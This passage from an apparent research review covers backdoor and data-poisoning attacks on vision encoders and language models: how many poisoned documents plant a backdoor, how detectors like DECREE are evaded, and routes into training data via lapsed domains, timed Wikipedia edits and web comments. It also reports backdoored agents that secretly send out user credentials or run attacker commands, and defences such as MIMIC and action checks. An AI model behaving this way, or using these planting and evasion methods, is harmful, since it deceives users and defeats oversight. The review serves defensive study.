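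Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, usually contain a pretrained image encoder that passes its features to a language model. Developers often freeze the encoder to avoid damaging it. LLaVA, for example, uses a frozen copy of CLIP. Fine-tuning the whole network would probably remove a backdoor like BadEncoder's, but developers who freeze the encoder don't do this.

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) presents BadVision, an attack on such encoders. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, which makes the encoder give any photograph the features of one picture the attacker chose. The language model then describes the chosen picture instead of the real one, and it can answer follow-up questions about it consistently. The attacker doesn't write these answers in advance and doesn't need to know which language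 model will use the encoder.

This requires more control than changing a label. A classifier might use 512 features for each image, while a vision-language model can use more than 40,000 numbers that also describe colours, background and other details. Poisoning the training data did not give enough control. When Liu and Zhang tried two such attacks on CLIP encoders, the similarity between triggered images and the chosen picture rose by no more than about 0.03. Their attack, BadVision, trains the encoder directly, and they report a success rate of over 99%. Across eight tests of visual understanding, the trigger caused a relative error of 77.6%.

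BadVision also evades DECREE in a different way from the attack that Feng and colleagues had tried. Liu and Zhang leave the features of triggered images close together, because spreading them out would spoil the false description. They instead train the encoder to respond normally to other patterns that might bring its features together, so DECREE's search can't easily find a substitute for the real trigger. They also start from a pattern that already moves the clean encoder's features towards the chosen picture, so the weights need to change less.

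### Removing the backdoor

A defender could try to clean an encoder without knowing whether it has a backdoor. One way is distillation, which trains a new network (the student) to imitate an existing one (the teacher). If the student is trained only on clean images, it should learn the encoder's ordinary behaviour but not its response to the trigger.

Han, Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* that an existing version of this defence failed on encoders. That version fine-tunes the suspect network on a little clean data and uses the result as the teacher. Without labels, the fine-tuned encoder lost useful knowledge and kept its backdoor, which could then pass to the student. They also tried training encoders to ignore the patches that DECREE had found, but this did not fully remove the backdoors because the patches were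 too unlike the real triggers.

Their own method, MIMIC, starts with a student whose weights are random, so it has no backdoor to begin with. The suspect encoder is the teacher, and the student copies some of its layers more closely than others. To decide which, MIMIC estimates the mutual information between each layer's output and the final features. This measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

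I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. On clean images, the estimated reduction in uncertainty rose towards the last layers, so the student copies those layers most closely. On triggered images, it stayed near zero in every layer, as expected if the trigger gives every image almost the same features and so leaves hardly any uncertainty to reduce.

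Han and colleagues also prove that the information cannot fall from one layer to the next. But the proof depends only on the order of the layers, so it should apply to triggered images too. Therefore, only the experiments support the claim that MIMIC separates good behaviour from bad. In tests using less than 5% of the clean data, MIMIC significantly reduced the success of two attacks and did better than seven other defences.

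In a harder test in *Poison-then-Hide*, MIMIC reduced attack success to below 4% in every case, but the backdoor partly returned when the user fine-tuned the cleaned encoder on harmless data. Attack success rose to 19.93% when MIMIC had learned from a truly clean encoder, and to 47.49% when it had learned only from a pruned copy of the backdoored one.

This may not be a fair test of the original method, which uses the suspect encoder as its teacher and needs no clean reference. A student that started from random weights and learned from a clean encoder should have had no backdoor to recover. Either the adapted version kept some of the suspect encoder's weights, or the trigger can also fool clean networks somewhat.

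Other defences had similar trouble with this attack. Pruning the fine-tuned model cut attack success from 87% to 20%, but clean accuracy fell from 93% to 62%. Further fine-tuning restored the accuracy but also raised attack success to 48%. DeDe, which tries to filter out triggered images, rejected 79% to 89% of clean ones. These results fit the conclusion of Reese and colleagues that complete removal is still unsolved, since a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains.

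CLIP-Inspector, a detector from 2026, was the exception. It is designed for versions of CLIP that users have adapted by tuning the text prompts, and it searches for triggers using images unrelated to the task. It flagged all five backdoored CLIP models, then used the triggers it found to repair them. After the repair, attack success fell to 2.15% and clean accuracy was 95.07%. The class names in a CLIP classifier probably help by giving the search specific targets. The method does not work on encoders such as ResNet-50 and DINOv2, which have no text encoder.

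## How many poisoned documents does it take to backdoor a language model?

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers train a language model on a huge collection of documents to predict each token from the ones before it. Most of the documents come from the web, where anyone can publish. If an attacker publishes documents that put a trigger before a certain kind of text, and they end up in the collection, the model may learn to produce that kind of text whenever the trigger appears. The attacker needs no access to the model, its code or the computers that train it. How practical the attack is depends largely on how many documents it requires.

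### The percentage assumption

Researchers have usually measured poisoning attacks by the share of the training data that the attacker controls. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes shares of 5% or lower as typical of earlier work on attacks and defences. Pretraining experiments used smaller shares. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted backdoors by poisoning 0.1% of the data, and trained models of every size on the same amount of text.

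Developers train larger models on more text. A common rule, Chinchilla-optimal training, is to use about 20 tokens for each of the model's parameters (its weights), so a model with 13 billion parameters gets 260 billion tokens. If an attacker needs to poison 0.1% of that, they have to publish 260 million tokens, roughly the length of 2,000 novels, and get all of them into the dataset. If the required percentage is the same for every model, the largest models are the hardest to attack, because they have the most clean data to dilute the poison.

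### 250 documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents a backdoor needs by keeping their number fixed while the clean data grew. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that much text, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, which gave 72 models.

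The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The behaviour does little harm, but researchers can measure it during pretraining. They could not do that with a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, because a model does not learn to refuse harmful requests until after pretraining.

Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a text's tokens are hard to predict:

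perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. The researchers took 300 passages that the models had not seen in training, had each model continue them with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down.

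With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training. Anthropic's published curves show increases of about 240 for the smallest model and 400 to 500 for the two largest. With 500 documents, all four sizes finished between about 355 and 460. With 100, the attack failed at every size.

The curves also show that the 7-billion and 13-billion models learned the backdoor, and began to produce gibberish, after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The 600-million model needed roughly 150 to 250, whether it trained on half the normal amount of text, the normal amount or double. The number therefore varies slightly, which favours the attacker because the largest models needed the fewest documents.

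### The count and the share

The average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them had 420,000 tokens. The 600-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was 0.0035%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, it was 0.00016%. The last column of this table shows how many documents of the same length it would take to fill 0.1% of each dataset.

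| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

An estimate based on 0.1% of the training data is too high by a factor of 29 for the smallest model and about 620 for the largest. The attacker needed no more than 250 documents to poison the largest model. If they had needed the same share of the training data that worked on the smallest model, they would have had to write about 5,400.

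These figures are upper limits. Souly and colleagues tried only three numbers of poisoned documents, so the smallest number that works reliably is between 100 and 250.

### Density and timing

To test other conditions without more full training runs, Souly and colleagues resumed training from partly trained copies of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published copies saved throughout its training. They mixed poisoned text into the resumed training. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger, a more controlled change than producing gibberish.

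Souly and colleagues varied the share of poisoned texts from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many the model had seen. But each poisoned text was less effective when more of them were packed into the same batch. A model adjusts its weights once per batch, using the average over the texts in it. A hundred poisoned texts therefore produce only one adjustment if they share a batch, but a hundred if each is in a different batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive adjustments towards the backdoor, though they did not test this directly.

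Another experiment fits that explanation. Training resumed from points about a quarter of the way, halfway and almost all the way through Pythia's original run, using only poisoned batches. The attack success rate was high after four batches, regardless of how much clean text the model had already seen. Each batch held 1,024 texts, so this took about 4,100 poisoned texts but only four adjustments to the model's weights. The figure of 250 applies only to documents scattered thinly through a long training run.

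### Fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models. They trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples that the attack needed hardly changed as the number of harmless examples in the data varied from 1,000 to 100,000.

They repeated the experiment on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its public fine-tuning service, where they also tested the switch to German. For the language switch, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples with datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. They fitted a formula to these results, where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples:

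attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

According to the formula, a success rate of 80% takes 32 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 37 in a dataset of 100,000. Both numbers are lower than those in the experiment, so the formula is a better guide to the trend than to the exact count. The number required grows very slowly, roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the size of the dataset. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

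The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. The learning rate controls how much the model changes at each training step. Raising it to 16 times its lowest setting reduced the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success on GPT-3.5 Turbo from 90 to 20. The order of the data also mattered in the Llama experiments, where the attack worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly. Poisoned examples at the start were mostly ineffective because the clean examples that followed removed the backdoor. Poisoned examples at the end worked if there were at least 100 of them, but not if the learning rate had shrunk to almost nothing by then, as it does under many training schedules.

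Testing the backdoored Llama on ordinary questions would not have revealed the backdoor. It got 75 of 100 easy science questions right, while a copy fine-tuned without poison got 50. Both did worse than the original model, which got 95, so the fine-tuning itself lowered the scores.

### Further clean training

Clean data weakens a backdoor more when it comes after the poison. Souly and colleagues continued training three of their backdoored Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. At the start, the trigger made all three switch language almost every time. The success rate then fell slowly in each model, at different speeds depending on how the poison had been mixed in. With only three models, the researchers drew no conclusion about why the speeds differed.

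In a model poisoned near the end of its original training schedule, clean training also made the backdoor more precise. At first the model sometimes switched to German after phrases that only resembled the trigger. These mistakes soon disappeared, while the response to the real trigger faded more slowly. A defender who tries phrases similar to a suspected trigger would therefore be less likely to notice the backdoor.

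Clean fine-tuning was more effective. After 100,000 clean examples, the success rate in Llama was close to zero, and a short simulated round of alignment training had a similar effect on Pythia.

### Why the number might stay constant

Clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so a model does not learn from them what should follow it. Adding billions of them therefore does not contradict the poisoned documents the way correctly labelled stop signs would contradict mislabelled ones. Training on clean documents can still weaken the backdoor by changing weights that the backdoor also uses, but the results on further clean training suggest that this happens slowly.

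General damage to a model, unlike a backdoor, depends on the share of its pretraining data that is corrupt. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting ordinary text when a share ε of that data was corrupt. The increase in perplexity followed a power law, Cεᵃ, where C and a depend on the model and the length of training. The share matters because corrupt and clean text pull the same predictions in different directions, whereas a backdoor's trigger appears only in the poisoned documents.

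Larger models also learn more from each example, and Souly and colleagues suggest this might be why extra clean data doesn't protect them. In the main experiment, model size and the amount of data grew together, so the larger models' faster learning could have hidden the effect of diluting the poison. But the 600-million and 2-billion models learned the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned documents when the amount of text varied fourfold. In the fine-tuning experiments, the model stayed the same while the clean data grew a hundredfold. Dilution therefore seems to have little effect, at least over those ranges.

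Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, looked for a mathematical explanation in a much simpler setting, a single artificial neuron that separates two classes. The attacker moves a share π of one class a distance α in the direction of the trigger and gives those examples the other label. Training on them shifts the weights of a linear model, which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, towards the trigger direction by an amount proportional to πα. Adding the trigger to an input then moves that input a distance α in the same direction, so the effect on the model's output is proportional to πα².

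A neuron that can also learn a new feature does something more useful to the attacker, because it builds a trigger detector. The detector's strength grows with πα² and its response to the trigger with α², which makes the total effect proportional to πα⁴. To get the same effect from a smaller share of the data, the attacker needs a stronger trigger:

- linear model: α ∝ π^(−1/2)
- model that learns features: α ∝ π^(−1/4)

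If the clean data grows 20-fold and the number of poisoned examples stays the same, π falls to a twentieth, and the trigger would have to be about 4.5 times as strong for the linear model but only 2.1 times as strong for the other. This helps to explain why dilution protects modern networks less than older theory predicted. It does not explain why the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant, because the trigger in the language-model experiments did not get stronger as the data grew. Seddik and Seddik confirmed their formulas on simulated data and small image datasets, but a neuron with two classes is much simpler than a language model.

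### Other behaviours need other numbers

Producing gibberish is probably one of the easiest behaviours to plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that no one has shown that 250 documents can install something as complex as a policy for stealing data, or that they work on a frontier model. Several experiments from 2026 provide evidence about complex behaviours.

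In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model to act as a software agent. Once the date reached a chosen year, the agent did what the user asked but also sent the user's credentials to the attacker, without mentioning this in its reply. The researchers varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 training runs and counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time.

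The backdoor was never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data. With about 1,000 or more, it was often installed. Its success showed no steady trend with the poisoned share of the data. This suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples. Near the threshold, the result also depended heavily on the random seed. Four runs that differed only in their seed ended with nearly the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

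The clean examples instead kept the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. An attacker who adds far too many poisoned examples is therefore likely to reveal the backdoor.

Simpler behaviours took far fewer fine-tuning examples. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where the trigger is the length of the input, 90 poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 91%. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports over 90% success with 23 examples on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and with 15 or fewer on a 7-billion-parameter model.

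The same number of poisoned documents can also succeed in one setting and fail in another. In one experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 100 poisoned examples gave at least 99% success in two attack scenarios, while three others stayed below 8% even with twice the poisoned share. *ToxScreen* (2026) planted several behaviours in models with up to 70 billion parameters and found no clear pattern. A backdoor that changed the sentiment of answers worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed at 7 and 70 billion. Another that caused wrong classifications worked on almost every model, including the largest, but succeeded only 2% to 15% of the time on the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

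### A harmful backdoor from pretraining

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest follow-up to the original experiment and shares two authors with the earlier paper. The team pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then trained them on clean data to carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program the attacker chose. The trigger was either a rare string of characters or an ordinary-looking type of file path.

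With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never worked in any of the five combinations of model and trigger tested. With about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of a dataset of 100 billion tokens, the file path trigger made the largest model run the attacker's command on 50.9% of requests in a single attempt, and on 92.7% in at least one of 32 attempts. The 32-attempt rates for the two smaller models were 51.9% and 13.1%. All three models had trained on the same number of poisoned documents, so these results are further evidence that larger models learn backdoors more easily.

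The failure with 250 documents is not quite directly comparable to the gibberish experiment, because Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged about 200 tokens and totaled only 50,000, an eighth of the earlier total. Their set of 2,500 documents, with about 500,000 tokens, is a closer match. With that set and the rare string as the trigger, the largest model had a success rate of 1.4% in 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues also measured success after the clean training that turned each model into an agent, while the earlier team measured gibberish during pretraining. A rate of zero could therefore mean that the model never learned the backdoor or that later training removed it.

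Their results with larger numbers do not fit a simple rule about counts or shares. These are the 32-attempt rates for the rare string:

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Share | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 4.0% |
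| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 10.5% |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model did best with a tenth of the documents and a quarter of the share. But the first three rows each report a single run, and results varied widely between runs. The 4.0% in the fourth row is the average of three runs that ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%. The documents' style also had a large effect. With the file path as the trigger, the largest model's rate fell from 92.7% to 3.2% when Hu and colleagues changed the style and kept the share at 0.1%.

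### How far the result reaches

There is good evidence that the number of documents needed stays nearly constant across scales for simple behaviours, and Pallakonda and colleagues found a similar threshold for a harmful behaviour in fine-tuning. The number depends on the behaviour, the trigger, the length and style of the documents, and the training settings. No experiment has yet shown that a harmful backdoor planted in pretraining takes the same number of documents at every scale.

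The largest model in the gibberish experiment had 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern continues beyond that. Developers often train a model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run, but the experiment went no higher than 40, and only for the two smallest models. Longer training puts more clean text between poisoned documents, which gives the model more time to forget the backdoor. It is unknown whether this would much increase the number of poisoned documents needed. Souly and colleagues also did not put their gibberish models through realistic safety training.

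### Why fine-tuned test models are different

Hu and colleagues report computing times that show why TrojAI's organisers fine-tuned existing language models instead of pretraining their own. Pretraining one 4-billion-parameter model took 4.5 days on 16 high-end graphics cards, so pretraining a hundred would take 450 days on the same cards. The 72 models in the gibberish experiment could not serve as a benchmark because none of them was clean.

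Fifty poisoned examples make up 0.05% of a fine-tuning set of 100,000, which is a small share for fine-tuning but about 300 times the share in the 13-billion-parameter model's pretraining data. Fine-tuning also adds the poison after pretraining, so a detector can look for the backdoor in the difference between the fine-tuned model and the public model it started from. A model poisoned in pretraining has no clean version to compare it with, because the poisoned documents were part of its data from the beginning.

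TrojAI's April 2024 models were easy to detect because they had memorised the trigger and a fixed response word for word. A model that has learned to write random gibberish after the trigger has no fixed response. It may also have learned many odd but harmless associations from rare strings on the web, and a detector would have to distinguish the planted association from those.

Resuming training from a half-trained public model, as in the Pythia experiments, would take less compute than training test models from scratch. But it would give the detector a clean earlier copy to compare with, and it would concentrate the poison in a few hundred steps instead of spreading it across all of training.

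## Can an outsider get such documents in, and does the backdoor last?

Souly and colleagues put their 250 poisoned documents into the training data themselves and tested the backdoor during pretraining. An outside attacker would also have to get the documents from the web into a developer's dataset, and the backdoor would have to survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot or an agent.

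### Lapsed domains

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies ten image datasets whose maintainers publish only a list of web addresses, with a label or caption for each image. Sharing the images themselves would be expensive and might breach copyright, so users download them from the original sites. Some of those sites have closed, and when a domain's owner stops paying for it, anybody can buy it and put a new image at the old address. Everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the new image, even though the list hasn't changed.

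At 2023 prices, $60 spent on lapsed domains would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions of captioned images. On the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images, because some domains had already lapsed during the nearly year-long collection. Carlini and colleagues bought a few domains from each dataset, served no images, and counted the requests for them. They could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

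The buyer controls the images but not the captions, so they must choose addresses whose captions suit their purpose. In a test on their own copy of LAION-400M, the researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The trained model then misclassified one chosen photograph 60% of the time, but the attack did not plant a backdoor with a trigger. Carlini and Terzis had planted such backdoors with a few hundred images, but they also wrote the captions.

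The researchers also checked two of the datasets for signs that someone had already done this and found none. One domain had a new owner and new images, but the owner was only showing advertisements.

Maintainers can prevent the attack by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. Six of the datasets now do this, and the most popular download tool can check the codes. But images with harmless changes also fail the check. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Users who require a match lose over 60% of the surviving images, which is a strong reason to skip the check. Three large datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had no hashes.

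### Wikipedia snapshots

Wikipedia forbids developers to crawl its live site and instead offers a copy of the whole encyclopedia twice a month. Volunteers undo much vandalism within minutes, but the copy keeps whatever was on a page when the copying program reached it. The program goes through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach a page and edit that page shortly before.

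Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of editing records to estimate that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of the English articles in a Wikipedia snapshot. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers made no edits themselves, and their figures ignore bans and limits on rapid editing, so a real attacker would manage much less. But an attacker who needs only a few hundred documents needs far less than 6.5% of the articles.

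The effect on a model also depends on how much of its data comes from Wikipedia. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) puts Wikipedia's share of one open dataset at 4.3%, so an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of that dataset. In a newer dataset, Dolma 3, Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents.

Carlini and colleagues suggested two fixes. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of them from a short-lived edit. Holding each copy for a day before release and applying trusted moderators' corrections would catch about 90% of the vandalism that editors eventually undo, compared with 50% after five minutes. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

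### What filtering removes

Most pretraining text comes from general web crawls, where an attacker can't know which pages a developer will keep. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that a comment posted on a random page would reach a training dataset. They copied 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, replaced existing comments in the copies with poisoned ones, and ran the copies through the filters used for Dolma 3.

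| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

Multiplying these gives 0.13%. Removing duplicate documents made no difference. The filters evaluate each page as a whole, so a poisoned comment under a good article gets through with the article. Advertisements, the other route that Graf and colleagues examined, failed completely because their content did not appear in the extracted text.

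At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 into the dataset. That total includes pages without comments. About 4% of pages with comments get through, so an attacker who targeted only those would need roughly 6,300 comments. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting, though they did not test it against the spam protection and moderators of real sites.

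A bigger problem with combining their estimate with the figure of 250 is that the comments were short, averaging 37.5 words. 250 of them would contain fewer than 10,000 words, compared with 420,000 tokens in the gibberish experiment by Souly and colleagues. Nobody has shown that so little text can plant a backdoor.

Filters also remove some kinds of poison more easily than others. Zhang and colleagues expect that a filter for improbable text might catch gibberish and a toxicity filter might catch some harmful answers, but that ordinary English would pass most filters. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed the gibberish but kept about two thirds of the false claims. In the agent experiments by Hu and colleagues, the most effective poisoned documents were ordinary-looking prose, which is harder to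 filter than the imitation chat transcripts they also tried.

Searching the data for a suspicious trigger or response isn't enough either. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught a language model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in its training data. They poisoned less than 0.005% of the training tokens. They designed the method to let dataset owners prove that somebody had trained on their data, but an attacker could use it too.

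All the percentages in the table describe one open set of filters. The developers of Dolma 3 and a few other open datasets publish their sources and tools. This lets outsiders make such estimates, but it also lets attackers test their text in advance. Graf and colleagues warn that the crawlers and filters of major AI companies may differ. Unless those companies publish similar details, outsiders cannot calculate how much poison would get through.

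### People who already seed the web

Some people are openly trying to influence AI models through web content. In January 2026, a project called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to add hidden links that lead AI companies' crawlers to faulty code. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the organisers want to damage AI systems because they see machine intelligence as a threat to humanity. According to the project's source, its members work for major US AI companies.

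A Reddit group started the same month spreads false stories for AI systems to pick up. It had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). The article says misinformation groups once got the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. That may not have involved training, because an AI search summary can draw on current web pages. Marketers also want to influence these summaries, and Underhill's *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (2026) reports that researchers could influence AI answers by manipulating public web content.

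None of these reports describes a trigger. The faulty code and false stories are meant to affect everyone who asks about the subject, so users can notice the result, and the false claims have to compete with accurate pages. A backdoor avoids both problems. The public cases show that people are willing to seed the web with such material, but not that anyone has planted a backdoor this way.

### Which behaviours survived later training

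Zhang and colleagues tested persistence by pretraining models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They poisoned 0.1% of the data with fake conversations between a user and an assistant. They then trained the models on clean data to be helpful and harmless, first with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate good answers, and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches it to favour the better of two answers. They counted an attack as persistent if the poisoned models still behaved measurably differently from clean ones after this training.

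| Attacker's goal | Trigger needed? | Result after later training |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service (writing gibberish) | Yes | Persisted, with gibberish on up to 100% of prompts |
| Context extraction (repeating a private prompt) | Yes | Persisted, and worked better in larger models |
| Jailbreak (answering harmful requests) | Yes | No consistent increase in harmful answers |
| Belief manipulation (preferring a product or false fact) | No | Persisted as a bias on new questions |

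The researchers then repeated the denial-of-service attack with less poison. The attack clearly persisted when poison made up 0.001% of the data, or one million tokens, but not at 0.0001%. One million tokens is about 2.4 times the total in the later gibberish experiment's 250 documents, so the two results are reasonably consistent.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary safety training overwrote the jailbreak backdoor. This is plausible because safety training teaches models how to respond to harmful requests, which is the behavior the backdoor changes. The harmful requests in the poisoned documents came from a public collection that the researchers also used for safety training. The models therefore first learned to comply with such requests when the trigger was present, then learned safe responses to requests of the same kind. Ordinary training does not similarly teach models to avoid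 writing gibberish after a rare string.

But the trigger still often made the models answer harmful requests with incoherent text, which the safety classifier did not count as harmful. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, trained on only about 5% of the full dataset, may not have been capable enough to learn coherent harmful answers. So the backdoor may have failed partly because the models were weak, and a stronger model might keep it.

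### Sleeper Agents and newer results

According to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) trained models to be helpful during evaluation but harmful in certain circumstances, such as when the prompt gave a particular year. The harmful behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model against it. Adversarial training could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

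Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors in that study by fine-tuning finished models on large amounts of malicious data, not during pretraining. Zhang and colleagues question whether a real attacker would have that kind of access. The Hubinger study shows that safety training can fail to remove a strong backdoor, but it does not show that a few documents from the web can create one.

Hu and colleagues have since followed a harmful backdoor from pretraining to a finished agent. In their most successful case, the attack hardly worked right after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. Clean fine-tuning taught it the format and so made the backdoor usable. The attack success rate over 32 attempts was 92.0% after fine-tuning and hardly changed during DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. After pretraining, the poisoned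 four-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean one.

This backdoor may have lasted because nothing in the later training contradicted it. Hu and colleagues suggest that their documents taught the model a false fact about what to do in a certain situation, which clean examples of computer use didn't correct. The jailbreak backdoor, by contrast, conflicted directly with safety training.

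Results for false beliefs are less consistent. Graf and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining tokens with claims that one brand was better than another. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this raised the preference for the favoured brand by 19.0 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean chat training. In a 65-million-parameter model, 7.4 of 18.6 points remained. The larger model lost more of the effect, although larger models were more vulnerable in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Zhang and colleagues found that such biases persisted in models up to 7 billion parameters. The studies used different training data, and Graf and colleagues tested only three pairs of brands, so these results don't establish a general rule about size.

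Results for backdoors planted by fine-tuning vary too. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo in which backdoors with short triggers almost stopped working after one round of safety retraining. Those with longer triggers still worked after several rounds.

### Defences for the data and for the model

Hashes, delayed snapshots and filters all act on the data, so only people who prepare or download a dataset can use them. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers strip comments from web pages, give less weight to sites where anyone can post without logging in, and compare copies of a page from different dates to find new user comments. Website owners can help by requiring accounts and limiting how fast people can post.

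Someone who receives a finished model can't do any of this. TrojAI assumed the defender was in that position, so Reese and colleagues treated the search for poisoned data as outside the programme's focus.

A defender can try to remove a backdoor from a finished model without knowing its trigger by planting a second backdoor. They fine-tune the model to respond to a trigger of their own, then train it to ignore that trigger, hoping that the original backdoor will disappear as well. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried this on an eight-billion-parameter agent in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*.

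In 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In some of the other cases, the attacker's trigger began to set off the defender's planted behaviour instead. After both steps, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. When a model had two to four original backdoors, the first step erased only about 36% of them. Even when the bad behaviour had gone, the researchers found signs in the model's middle layers that it still detected the trigger. They had planted all the original backdoors by fine-tuning, so the method still needs testing on backdoors from pretraining.

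Hu and colleagues favour checking an agent's actions before they run. Whatever the trigger was, a harmful command is still visible as a command, so the operator can block it, ask a person to approve it, or run the agent in an isolated environment with few permissions. This wouldn't help with a chatbot that gives biased advice, because its harmful output is ordinary text.

Zhang and colleagues also propose that developers put harmless backdoors into their own large pretraining runs, at several levels of poisoning. Because they would know the triggers, they could measure which backdoors survived each stage of training. The resulting models could also be used to test detectors on backdoors from full-scale pretraining.

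## Can a backdoor be written into the weights, or proved undetectable?

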